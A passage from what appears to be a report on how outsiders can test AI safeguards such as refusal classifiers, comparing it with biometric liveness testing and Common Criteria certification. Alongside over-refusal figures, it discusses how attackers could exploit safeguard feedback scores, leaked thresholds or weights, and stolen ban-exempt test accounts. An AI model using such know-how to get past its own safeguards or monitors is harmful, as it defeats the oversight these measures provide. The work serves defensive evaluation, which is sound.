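Refusal training is harder to isolate because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A helpful-only model is a separate version that may differ in other ways, so comparing it with the public model doesn't measure the effect of refusal training alone.

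Of the six choices, an off switch gives an attacker the most immediate benefit, since anyone who steals the tester's password gets the unprotected model. The tester could also be the attacker, as in Charnock and colleagues' example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack. They recommend screening personnel, limiting each person's access to what their role requires, and using temporary accounts that disable themselves. The AI Security Institute keeps lists naming who may see what, and uses code names for companies and test exercises. A developer could reduce the danger further by letting testers turn off only one layer at a time, but testers would then have no unprotected model to use as a baseline.

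### Fixed versions and operating points

A test result applies only to the exact version and configuration tested, called the target of evaluation. Testers can't always tell which version they tested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as one of the judges, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the change was a field in the log that named the model behind each reply. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one set of cases and 32% in another, so comparing the sets would partly have meant comparing the models.

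Results can differ a great deal between versions. In Yang's main run, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 4 of the 379 harmless ones. In a later run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 but wrongly flagged 76. The version probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because an earlier run under the same Sonnet 4.6 label produced 38 misses and 6 false alarms. Testers therefore need to record the instructions and how they submitted the cases, as well as the version number.

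A safeguard's version should also cover its classifiers and their thresholds. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" in its cybersecurity classifiers, a band of probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. The company can widen or narrow this margin, and made it wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Two tests of Fable 5 with different margins therefore test different systems.

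Distinct versions also let testers measure a change. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new cybersecurity classifier, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers found both very strong. The company acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and a tester with access to both versions could measure how much more often.

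The false refusal rate at a fixed threshold varies with what people ask. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their detectors to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. With that detector, their system refused 26% of harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. A developer that reports an operating point should therefore say which harmless requests it used to measure the false refusal rate.

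A fixed version helps attackers because a working jailbreak keeps working. Frequent updates remove that advantage but also make test results out of date. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most external evaluations. A developer that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, like the hypothetical one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, would go through about 28 versions in that time. A single failure rate for the whole period would average results from versions no longer in use.

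The developer can avoid most of this conflict by keeping a frozen copy for testers while the public version changes. Charnock and colleagues want testers to keep this access after a newer model replaces the old one, so that others can repeat the tests. The tester then needs to run a smaller set of attacks on the public version occasionally to check whether the original result still roughly holds. For a safeguard that changes daily, it may be more useful to measure the update process, for example by reporting a new jailbreak and timing how long the developer takes to block it and its close variants.

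### Logs and reason codes

A reason code is a short label for why a system declined a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how recent Claude models report this to the software using them. When a classifier declines a request, the software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a category that names the policy area. The model's own refusals carry the same mark, but Anthropic says the category identifies the classifier responsible for a block. A tester can therefore count the biology classifier's refusals separately, for example.

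If layers run in sequence, an ordinary log records only the layer that stopped each request. Suppose filter A stops 9,500 of 10,000 attacks and passes 500 to filter B, which stops 475. The log gives the correct joint miss rate of 0.25%, but it doesn't show how B would have handled the other 9,500 attacks, which matters if someone later finds a reliable way past A. During tests, the developer can solve this by running every layer on every request, even those an earlier layer has blocked.

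The log also has to distinguish between outcomes. One of Yang's judges often sent dangerous actions to a human for review. It missed 1.4% of them if a referral counts as a catch, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing this rule reversed five of the study's conclusions. The right rule depends on whether anybody is available to review the referrals. AI safeguards that pass requests to a weaker model raise a similar question, because the weaker model may still give a useful answer.

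Telling users when a safeguard has blocked a request helps attackers as well as testers, and it may lead to more harmless requests being blocked. When Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguard visible, it warned that keeping visible safeguards robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers, according to a repost of the announcement, *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. This was Anthropic's forecast about its own safeguard, and it did not say how large the increase would be.

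More detailed feedback helps an attacker more. A category shows which safeguard to get around, and a numerical score would also show whether a reworded request had come closer to passing. The developer can show the public only the category and keep the scores in a private log for testers. It could also withhold the log until the test is over, which would be fine for counting failures on a fixed set of prompts. But human red-teamers learn from each attempt, so without the log they would probably find fewer weaknesses, and the safeguard would look stronger than it is.

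Developers can also make feedback expensive by limiting the number of requests or closing accounts that trigger many blocks. Both measures affect testers too.

### Test accounts exempt from bans

A red-teamer who sends hundreds of requests about nerve agents looks like an attacker, and a good monitoring system will close the account. Limits on the number of requests can also keep testers from getting statistically meaningful results, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so a tester limited to 100 requests a day would need a month to show this.

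Exempting the tester from bans solves this problem, but the tester then no longer measures the system the public uses. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success and the developer bans an account after five attempts. An attacker with one account succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. A tester with an exempt account and 200 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The tester's result greatly overstates the danger from someone with a single account, but it is about right for someone who can get 40 accounts. The strength of the ban therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to get another account, which the tester can't measure with an exempt account.

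Clymer and colleagues' safety case accounts fairly well for testers' exemption from bans by adding the time a real attacker would lose to bans. This works only if the monitoring system keeps running on test accounts and records its decisions without enforcing them. Because an account's history can affect its safeguards, an exempt account could also face weaker or stronger classifiers than an ordinary one. With prior agreement, a tester could check for this by sending a small sample of the same prompts from new accounts that the developer can't identify.

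A stolen exempt account would give an attacker unlimited practice. The developer can reduce the damage by setting an expiry date, capping total requests and restricting the account to the subjects in the test plan. Charnock and colleagues also recommend audit trails, which record who connected and what they did. Audit trails can conflict with testers' need for secrecy. The AI Security Institute, for example, wants guarantees that developers won't log its prompts. As a compromise, the developer could record the time, the account and each layer's decision, but not the text of the request. This would reveal an unusual burst of activity but not a tester seeking real help with a weapon, so the developer would still have to choose its testers carefully.

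### Thresholds, weights and training data

Disclosing a safeguard's internal details lets testers measure things they couldn't learn from any number of ordinary requests. If testers know the threshold and can see the scores, they can calculate the false positive and false negative rates at every threshold, not just the one in use. If they have a classifier's weights, they can run it on their own computers as often as they like, without showing the developer their prompts. With the safety training data, they can check whether it includes questions from the test.

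The same details would also help an attacker a good deal. Someone with a copy of the classifier can practise against it unmonitored, and the developer can't take the copy back. The training data for a weapons classifier may itself contain dangerous requests and answers. Most of the writers who favour transparency therefore don't ask developers to publish everything. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing the design, the evaluation methods and the main hazards, but sharing filter thresholds and red-team prompts only through trusted channels. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information about how a developer trains a model to behave well, which generally reveals no specific weakness, from details of a particular monitor or classifier, which might.

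Companies sometimes accept that they can safely publish an outline of their security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers partly on whether they disclose their security practices. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, but both disclosed enough to earn this point. The index argues that disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all. This seems plausible for a general account of security practices, but it doesn't show that publishing a threshold would be equally harmless.

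### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the system, as long as the key, a small piece of secret information, remains hidden. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later put it more bluntly by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used." Computer security specialists apply the principle well beyond ciphers, and they criticize systems that depend on a hidden design as "security by obscurity." By this standard, a safeguard is inadequate if it fails once people know how it works.

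Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, think that AI developers can learn from this history, but they concede that secrecy can help, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works has to find out first. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates false confidence and keeps away people who would find and report flaws. *Blueprints of Trust* makes the same case, citing open-source software, where public scrutiny uncovered more flaws and shortened the time to fix them.

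Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix its flaws promptly. A software bug often has a definite fix, but retraining a classifier against one jailbreak may not stop close variants, or may make the classifier refuse more harmless requests. Publication could therefore expose weaknesses for longer than the software example suggests.

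Classifiers also lack anything that works like a key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set two conditions for a legitimate secret in a machine learning defence: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. The internal details of a classifier don't meet both:

- **Threshold.** The developer can change it in seconds, but only within a narrow range, because every value produces different error rates. One random key is as good as another. An outsider may also be able to estimate the threshold from which requests the system blocks.
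- **Weights.** Replacing them means retraining the classifier, and the new version may share many of the old one's blind spots. Yang's judges missed many of the same actions even when different companies had built them.
- **Training data.** Once it leaks, the developer can add examples but can't make attackers forget the old ones.

*The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a way to detect manipulated inputs from unusual activity inside a neural network. The rules for what counts as unusual are meant to work somewhat like a cryptographic key, because the defender can change them after a leak. The demonstration included a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a much simpler task than judging whether a conversation about virology is dangerous.

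People draw opposite conclusions when a safeguard has no secret key that can be replaced. A developer may argue that the hidden details are part of the protection, so publishing them would weaken it. A critic may reply that such a system relies on obscurity and that its owner should expect the details to leak. Both can be right, because they disagree largely about how much harder secrecy makes an attack, and for how long.

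*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) argues that people can hide a key but not an algorithm, even though a computer stores both as strings of bits. The difference, it argues, is mostly practical, because working out how an algorithm works is usually much easier than finding the key. That is certainly true of software that attackers can take apart on their own machines. But a classifier on the developer's servers gives them only its responses, so they may need much longer to learn how it works.

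A developer could measure how much secrecy contributes by giving one red team the thresholds and design documents, giving an equally skilled team only a normal account, and comparing what each spends to get through. If the informed team needs $500 and the other needs $5,000, secrecy makes the attack ten times as expensive. Reporting only the $5,000 would be misleading, because that figure holds only until somebody leaks the documents. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker with full knowledge, since a defence that withstands one will also withstand attackers who know less, but the reverse doesn't follow. The informed team's figure is therefore safer to rely on, and the gap between the two figures measures how much protection the developer would lose in a leak.

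Hall and colleagues acknowledge that, under Goodhart's law, publishing the measure an AI system optimises can make the system less useful. This problem has no good parallel in computer security, since publishing a cipher's design doesn't make the cipher less useful. But without the measure, outsiders would have a very incomplete picture of how the AI system works.

### Three tiers of disclosure

Developers can share more with a tester than with the public, and Charnock and colleagues propose three tiers for doing so. One part of the scheme covers safeguards directly:

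| Tier | What the developer shares about its safeguards | What it adds for a safeguard test |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of the safeguards and the types of incidents it tracks | The tester can plan attacks that cover every layer |
| Substantial | The structure of the filters and refusal logic, their thresholds and their measured performance | The tester can check the reported error rates at the actual operating point |
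| Comprehensive | Direct access to the classifiers, the safety training data and internal rules such as limits on employee access | The tester can examine a classifier alone and look for overlap between training and test questions |

Charnock and colleagues pair minimal information with black-box access, substantial information with grey-box access and comprehensive information with white-box access. They suggest the lowest level for minor updates to an existing model, and the highest for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. The boundary between the upper two tiers is slightly unclear because the paper mentions filter thresholds in both, so a developer that promises "substantial" disclosure should say whether it will disclose those thresholds.

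For safeguard testing, the substantial tier looks like the best starting point. It gives the tester the operating point without requiring the developer to hand over a working copy of the classifier. Under the minimal tier, the tester has to trust the developer's figures. The comprehensive tier is worth the extra risk mainly when the tester has to find out why a safeguard fails, or suspects the developer trained it on the test.

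Charnock and colleagues propose controlled access to limit the risk of comprehensive disclosure. Testers would examine filters and thresholds for a limited time in a monitored environment, with an audit trail of their actions and access only to what they need. They could use the classifier through an API while it stays on the developer's servers, or they could visit the developer's offices. Other industries already use such arrangements for sensitive audits. However, these arrangements take staff time that a developer may not have, and an evaluator who works for several companies could still accidentally carry knowledge from one to another.

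Controlled access also brings back the problem of keeping test questions private, since the tester has to run them on the developer's servers. If the tester takes a copy of the classifier instead, the developer has to trust the tester to protect it. To keep both the questions and the classifier private, the two sides would have to agree on a neutral place to run the test or use cryptographic methods.

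## Evidence from biometric testing laboratories

Neutral laboratories already measure how well face and fingerprint recognition products detect fakes. They receive a working copy of a vendor's product, attack it with fakes they have made, and count how many get through. Most vendors' detection methods are secret, but the laboratories' procedures are public and show in some detail what an outsider needs to measure a secret safeguard.

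### Photos, masks and replayed videos

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face has to check that the face matches the one on file and that a live person is there. Someone can try to fool it with a photo, a mask or a video played on another phone. Specialists call this a presentation attack, and they call the part of the product that looks for it presentation attack detection or liveness detection. Banks and government agencies use the same technology when a new customer proves their identity online with a selfie and a picture of a document.

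The detector has a lot in common with an AI safeguard. Vendors train it on examples, people keep looking for ways around it, and vendors have commercial and security reasons to keep its workings secret. It can also err in the same two ways, by accepting a fake or turning away a genuine user.

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), is an international standard that covers how to test presentation attack detectors and report the results. It does not standardise specific detection mechanisms or give detailed information about algorithms and sensors, so a vendor can use any method and a laboratory can still test the product. The two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, are taking the same approach in a newer project, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, which also leaves out the mechanisms and the models behind them.

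The standard's main error rates correspond closely to the ones for AI safeguards:

| Rate in the standard | What the tester counts | Closest match for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Attack presentation classification error rate | Fakes of one type that the detector takes for a live person | Attack success rate against one layer |
| Impostor attack presentation accept rate | Fakes of one type that the whole product accepts as the real user | Attack success rate against the full system |
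| Bona fide presentation classification error rate | Genuine users whom the detector takes for attackers | False refusal rate |

Both attack rates apply to one type of fake at a time, meaning fakes made in the same way from different people's faces or fingers. An ISO/IEC example shows why this matters. A tester presents ten types of fake 100 times each. System 1 catches 90% of all the fakes and System 2 catches 85%. But System 1 catches every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, whereas System 2 catches 85% of each type. System 1 is worse in a security analysis, because an attacker who finds out about the tenth type can get past it every time. Averaging an AI safeguard's results over many attacks can hide a universal jailbreak in the same way.

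The standard doesn't include a pass mark, so vendors can't call a product "ISO certified", according to *PAD Testing* (2022), a guide from the accredited test laboratory iBeta. iBeta sets its own limits, under which no attack may succeed at its first level and at most 1% may succeed at its second. It also defines the attacker partly by budget, with $30 of materials for each type of fake at the first level and $300 at the second. Clients can't choose the attacks. A vendor's claim of conformity with the standard therefore means very little unless the vendor also names the laboratory's level and limits.

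### The FIDO Alliance's procedure

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, has added pass marks and a certificate to biometric testing. Version 4.1 of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers biometric components for devices that people use to log in, and face verification for remote identity checks. Laboratories accredited by the alliance carry out the tests.

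The vendor first submits a target of evaluation, which has to include everything that contributes to the decision, from the sensor to the software that accepts or rejects the user. So a vendor can't get a certificate for a good matching algorithm alone if the algorithm depends on a camera that takes poor images.

The vendor also writes an Allowed Integration Document, which sets out how other companies may build the component into their products and the environment it should work in. The laboratory checks that nothing the document allows could interfere with the component. For example, if the vendor allows a protective cover over the camera, the laboratory must confirm that the cover does no harm, with a test if reasoning isn't enough. Vendors of login components also supply samples that represent the range of permitted configurations, such as different thicknesses of glass. An AI developer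 whose model other companies build on could write an equivalent document, listing the settings for which its safeguard claim still holds.

The vendor supplies a test harness, an interface for running tests and recording decisions. The FIDO Alliance requires the harness to let the tester select the operating point, show whether the product accepted or rejected each person, indicate when the sensor failed to capture anything, and log every interaction. The harness must also save the data behind each decision so the laboratory can later compare every volunteer's samples with everyone else's records without calling people back.

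A vendor could supply a test harness that performs better than the product. The alliance guards against one version of this by having the laboratory run the saved data through the vendor's offline software in the original order, which must produce exactly the same sequence of decisions as the live system. Someone testing an AI classifier through a private interface would need a similar check, such as sending a sample of the same prompts through the public service and comparing the results.

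The vendor chooses the threshold, but it stays fixed for the whole test. The laboratory uses it to measure how often the product rejects genuine users, accepts ordinary strangers and accepts fakes. The vendor therefore can't report the rate of accepted fakes from a strict setting and the rate of rejected genuine users from a lenient one.

The rules on custody are probably the most useful for AI. If a product is only software and works with ordinary cameras, the vendor delivers it as a software container, a package that can run on the laboratory's own computers or rented ones. The laboratory has complete control of the container and exclusive access to it during the test. A cloud provider may supply the computers but must not have access to the software or the data. The vendor must not receive the test images or keep them for later use.

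This arrangement keeps the vendor's code and the laboratory's images private, provided that the vendor trusts the laboratory with a working copy. A developer could deliver a safeguard classifier in the same way. Testing the full system would be harder because the developer would also have to hand over the language model, which it may guard much more closely.

The FIDO Alliance is less strict about keeping the attacks secret. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials "well in advance of testing". The alliance also receives the recipes, so it can keep the attacks roughly equivalent between laboratories. A vendor could use the advance notice to train its detector on those particular fakes. The laboratory tailors four of the fourteen attack types to the product's technology, which makes the test more demanding, but the vendor gets those recipes too. Testers would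 probably need to withhold more to keep AI developers from tuning their safeguards to the test.

Laboratories should also switch off any limit on repeated attempts, since it would interrupt the test. For remote face verification, the alliance separately requires the finished product to allow no more than five tries. Even with that limit, a fake with an independent 7% chance of passing on each try has about a 30% chance of passing at least once. The limit therefore needs a separate test, as do account bans when AI test accounts are exempt from them.

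After the test, the laboratory writes a report that describes the product, including its detection mechanisms, and gives the result for each type of fake. It sends the report to the vendor and then to the alliance. The laboratory may not share the report with anyone else, but the vendor may. The detailed log stays at the laboratory. For login components, the certificate gives the level the product reached, so a customer can learn which limit the product met but not which fake came closest to breaking it, unless the vendor publishes the report. Most researchers would want much more disclosure from an AI developer, but the measurement is still independent, and the vendor gets it without making its mechanism public.

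### How many fakes may get through

For the attack test, 15 volunteers enrol with the product. The laboratory then chooses six Level A and eight Level B attack types. An amateur with standard equipment could carry out a Level A attack within a day, for instance by printing a photo from social media. A Level B attack may take up to a week and some skill, or need material that is harder to get, such as a video of the victim. The test leaves out Level C, which covers attacks by experts with specialised equipment, such as realistic silicone masks.

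The laboratory makes one fake of each type for each volunteer, 14 × 15 = 210 in all, and presents each one ten times. Each type therefore gets 15 × 10 = 150 trials, and the whole test has 2,100. The FIDO Alliance sets these limits:

| Product and level | Limit for each type | Overall limit |
|---|---|---|
| Login component, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15%, or 22 of 150 | None |
| Login component, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7%, or 10 of 150 | None |
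| Remote face verification | 7%, or 10 of 150 | 4%, or 84 of 2,100 |

Suppose product X stops every fake of 13 types but accepts 11 of the 150 fakes of the remaining type. Its rate for that type is 11 ÷ 150 = 7.3%, so it fails BioLevel 2, although it accepts only 11 ÷ 2,100 = 0.5% of all the fakes. Product Y accepts 8 of the 150 fakes of every type. At 5.3% for each type it passes BioLevel 2, even though it accepts 112 fakes in total, about ten times as many as product X. Y would fail as a remote face verification product, where the overall limit is 84. A pass mark for an AI safeguard would likewise need a limit for each type of attack, to fail safeguards with one serious weakness, and an overall limit, to fail those that are slightly weak everywhere.

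The alliance also decides in advance how to count awkward cases. If the sensor doesn't respond to a fake at all, the trial counts as a failed attack, because some products are designed to handle a suspected attack that way.

These limits apply to the raw counts. A product that accepts 10 of 150 fakes passes, but its true rate of accepting fakes could be as high as about 11%, using the kind of 95% bound described earlier. That bound assumes independent trials, and ten presentations of the same mask are unlikely to be independent. The FIDO Alliance says that vendors aim well below the limits so that they don't fail by bad luck. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how vendors are likely to behave, not a laboratory measurement.

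The alliance is more careful about false accepts, which happen when the product mistakes an ordinary stranger for the owner. The upper end of an 80% confidence interval must be below the limit, so a small or unlucky sample counts against the vendor. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests 25 people against a limit of 1 in 100. At BioLevels 1+ and 2+, it tests 245 people against a limit of 1 in 10,000. One passage in the requirements gives BioLevel 1+ the looser limit and BioLevel 2 the stricter one. This looks like a mistake, because it contradicts both the table of criteria and the statistical section, and 25 people form only 300 pairs, far too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000.

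At the levels with 25 people, the vendor must fill this gap with a self-attestation. It tests at least 245 people, reports a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, and sends the evidence to the laboratory. The laboratory checks that the vendor followed the procedure and that the laboratory's own results are consistent with the claim. If 25 volunteers give ten samples each and the laboratory compares each sample with the other 24 people's records, it makes 25 × 24 × 10 = 6,000 comparisons. A single false accept would give a rate of about 0.017%, which contradicts a claim of 0.01%.

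A result with no false accepts is weaker evidence. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, twice what the vendor claimed, the laboratory would still find no false accepts about 30% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. But the arrangement gives the vendor a reason to be honest without making the laboratory repeat the whole study. AI developers run far more tests than any outsider can, so an independent tester could likewise use a small sample to catch badly exaggerated claims.

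### Changing attacks and changing limits

The FIDO Alliance publishes a revision history, which shows how often it has had to change the test:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2018 (draft) | A product must accept fewer than 20% of fakes for five of six Level A types and three of four Level B types, and fewer than 50% for every type |
| August 2020 | The limit becomes 7% |
| September 2021 | A lower level with a 15% limit joins the 7% level; Level B types rise from six to eight, and volunteers fall from 25 to 15 |
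| August 2023 | Deepfake videos join Levels A and B |
| April 2024 | The programme expands to remote face verification |

Under the 2018 draft, a product could have passed even if a fake fooled it almost half the time. The limit then became much stricter, but the alliance later added an easier level. Anyone comparing two certificates therefore needs to know which version of the requirements each product met.

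The deepfake entry shows how an attack can become easier without changing in kind. In the current version, a cheap and readily available tool that animates a single photo counts as Level A. A similar tool that needs several images or a video of the victim counts as Level B, and more sophisticated tools count as Level C, which the laboratory doesn't test. The alliance expects to revise these ratings as knowledge about attacks spreads. If a product passed before August 2023, its certificate isn't evidence that it copes well with deepfakes, although it may. AI jailbreaks that require an expert today may likewise become public tools, so a claim about how well a safeguard resists novices can become false even if the safeguard doesn't change.

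In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta, director of the test laboratory CLR Labs, explains that the best detectors easily recognise an attack shown on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's data with their own before the product analyses it. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* consider this much easier to scale than holding up masks, because an attacker who finds a way in can reuse it many times.

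The 30107 series covers only attacks at the sensor, so a product can pass every test in it and still be open to injection. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors of remote face verification to document their protections against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documentation and doesn't try the attacks. The alliance says future versions may include such attacks.

In July 2026, the only formal specification in operation for detecting biometric injection attacks was still *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), from the European standards committee CEN, according to Biometric Update. The project page for the international equivalent, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, lists it as a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article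 by a laboratory that sells such tests, gives 2027 as the international standard's planned publication date. For several years, then, a vendor could truthfully advertise a face check as laboratory-tested although no laboratory had tested it against injection attacks, which are among the most worrying.

The first working draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) measures security differently from the FIDO test. The evaluation starts with a "security target", a document listing what the product protects, which threats the evaluator will consider and how the product counters them. The evaluator then tries at least ten types of attack. One successful attack is enough to identify a vulnerability, but the evaluator must reproduce it at least once to show that an attacker could exploit it.

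The evaluator rates each successful attack by difficulty, much as evaluators do under Common Criteria, a certification scheme for security products. An attack harder than the product's target level doesn't count against it. The evaluator also tests the product with genuine users, because a product that rejects too many of them can't pass. The draft gives 15% as an example of too many.

This difference comes partly from professional habits. In Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, a participant named Hughes explains that biometrics specialists estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, while people in computer security ask "did I get in or not?" The second approach seems to suit jailbreaks better, because a reliable jailbreak keeps working, while a person holding up a mask may need luck on each attempt.

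### Results outside ideal conditions

A test result can also mislead because real users don't behave like volunteers in a well-lit laboratory. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*. They recruited 634 paid volunteers in September 2024, photographed them with three models of phone, and ran the pictures through nine commercial detectors from different vendors. All nine were passive, meaning they judge a picture without asking the user to blink or turn their head. The vendors had set them to reject 1% of genuine users.

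The study had three scenarios. In two, a staff member guided the volunteers, first in ordinary office light and then in near darkness. In the third, volunteers followed instructions on the phone and an app took the picture automatically, in light as bright as an office's. All the volunteers took part in the automatic scenario, and about half took part in the other two. A detector met the benchmark if it rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on the phone where it performed worst.

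| Scenario | Detectors that met the benchmark | Modelled error rate of a typical detector |
|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, no guidance | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff guidance | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

The modelled rates come from a regression that separates the effect of the scenario from differences between vendors and phones. Low light roughly quadrupled the odds of a wrong rejection, and automatic capture doubled them. Individual results varied widely. One detector rejected almost nobody in office light, but in low light it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and only 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. Another rejected up to 44% even in office light, despite its 1% target. Howard and colleagues found almost as much variation between phones as between vendors.

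The study tested only genuine users, so it doesn't show whether the detectors also missed more fakes in the dark. But both kinds of error depend on the detector's threshold. Howard and colleagues warn that a company whose customers keep getting rejected may loosen that threshold, and the detector would then miss more attacks even in good light. A developer under pressure from annoyed biologists could loosen an AI classifier in the same way.

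The study also exposes a gap in the FIDO procedure. Laboratories vary lighting, pose and expression when they test genuine users, but the FIDO Alliance says the test plan need not cover environments that may cause more false rejections, which it treats mainly as an inconvenience. The equivalent gap for AI safeguards would be to measure false refusals on neatly written questions but not on long conversations, other languages or half-finished code. To get a realistic false refusal rate, testers have to sample the conditions of use as carefully as the attacks.

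Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on a larger US government test that did include fakes. The Department of Homeland Security tested 18 detectors, and the results were published in March 2026. Of the 12 passive detectors, eight met the department's limit for wrong rejections, but only one met the limit for missed attacks. Three of the six active detectors, which ask the user to do something, met the limit for missed attacks. One of these three missed no attacks but rejected slightly too many genuine users.

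These results are hard to reconcile with the view of a specialist quoted in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*, who calls presentation attack detection "fairly mature at this point". The best products do seem mature, since the top passive detector missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users. But buyers could not have assumed the same of the other products, even though all nine vendors in the study by Howard and colleagues claimed that their detectors could catch highly sophisticated attacks.

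The department gave the detectors code names in its results, and two companies with good scores then identified themselves. Anonymity may persuade more vendors to take part, but the public then mostly learns which ones did well. An AI testing programme that promised anonymity would probably have the same problem, and with only a handful of leading developers, people might soon work out which developer each code name referred to.

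### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Biometric laboratories appear to have three advantages over people who test language models: they can list the attacks, the product stays the same, and they know for certain when an attack has succeeded. The third is the best supported. The laboratory made the mask used in a test, so the product fails whenever it accepts that mask. Nobody has to judge whether an unlocked phone is useful to a thief, whereas someone grading a language model has to judge whether each answer is useful to an attacker, and graders make mistakes.

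The 14 attack types in a FIDO test are a sample of the possible attacks, much like a set of jailbreak prompts. ISO/IEC acknowledges that the number of possible attack types may be large or indeterminate. Fingerprint fakes alone come in tens of thousands of types if one counts differences in material, thickness, moisture and so on, and a detector's results on one set may not hold for a new material. A more skilled tester may also get more fakes through, and two laboratories may not reproduce each other's error rates.

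Physical fakes are limited because somebody has to make each one and hold it up to a sensor. A jailbreak is text, so attackers can copy it effortlessly and generate thousands of variations automatically. Injection attacks are more like jailbreaks in this respect, which is another reason the injection draft is the better model. A FIDO transaction should last no more than 30 seconds and always ends in a yes or a no. An attacker can talk to a chatbot for hours and spread a harmful request over many innocent questions, so it is less obvious what a tester should count as one trial.

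ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Phones receive updates, but hosted AI services can change much faster. iBeta says a full FIDO test takes two to three months, so if a developer retrains a safeguard daily, a laboratory would need to test a frozen copy and occasionally check the public version.

In other respects, AI safeguards are easier to test. Testers can run thousands of prompts overnight and repeat them after every update. Laboratories often can't automate tests of biometric detectors, because many detectors use extra sensors whose signals are hard to record and replay. Developers of hosted AI services can also watch attackers practise, whereas the FIDO Alliance assumes that anyone can buy a biometric product and experiment on it at home.

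The rules about custody, fixed thresholds and matching the test harness to the real product don't depend on the type of attack, so an AI developer could adopt them with few changes. The pass marks would transfer badly, because attacks on AI can be easier to repeat. A limit of 10 successful attacks in 150 trials makes some sense if each success requires a new mask and some luck, but if one of the 10 is a prompt that anyone can copy, the safeguard may stop almost nobody once the prompt has spread.

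## Evidence from security certification, and schemes proposed for AI

Computer security evaluators often rate the difficulty of the easiest attack they can find, rather than counting how many attacks succeed. Their best-known scheme is Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), which governments use to certify products such as smart cards and passport chips. Under this scheme, a vendor can keep a design secret from the public but disclose it to a licensed laboratory, an arrangement that AI developers could copy. Two serious flaws in certified chips, ROCA and EUCLEAK, provide evidence of how well this arrangement works.

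### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The vendor first writes a security target, which ties the evaluation to one product version and a list of threats. The vendor then hires a laboratory and gives it samples and confidential design documents. In Europe, independent accredited laboratories carry out these evaluations under public certification bodies, such as the BSI in Germany and ANSSI in France (Roche 2024, *EUCLEAK*). If the evaluation is successful, the certification body issues a certificate for that version and publishes a report that omits confidential details.

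An evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At the lowest level, evaluators work mainly from a description of the product's functions and from their own tests. From EAL4 upwards they also examine at least part of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply formal mathematical arguments about the design. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the evaluation exceeded the level's requirements in some respect. The level covers only the threats in the security target, so even a product with a very high level may still be open to an attack that the vendor left out.

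The laboratory also looks for vulnerabilities, and a separate scale from 1 to 5 sets how capable an attacker the product has to withstand. Evaluators score each attack by the time, skill, equipment, access and inside knowledge it takes. The real point tables are more detailed than this illustration, in which a product at the top level has to withstand every attack that scores below 25:

| What the attack takes | Points if the design is public | Points if the design is secret |
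|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of work | 4 | 4 |
| An expert | 6 | 6 |
| Specialised equipment | 4 | 4 |
| Several days with the device | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 25 |

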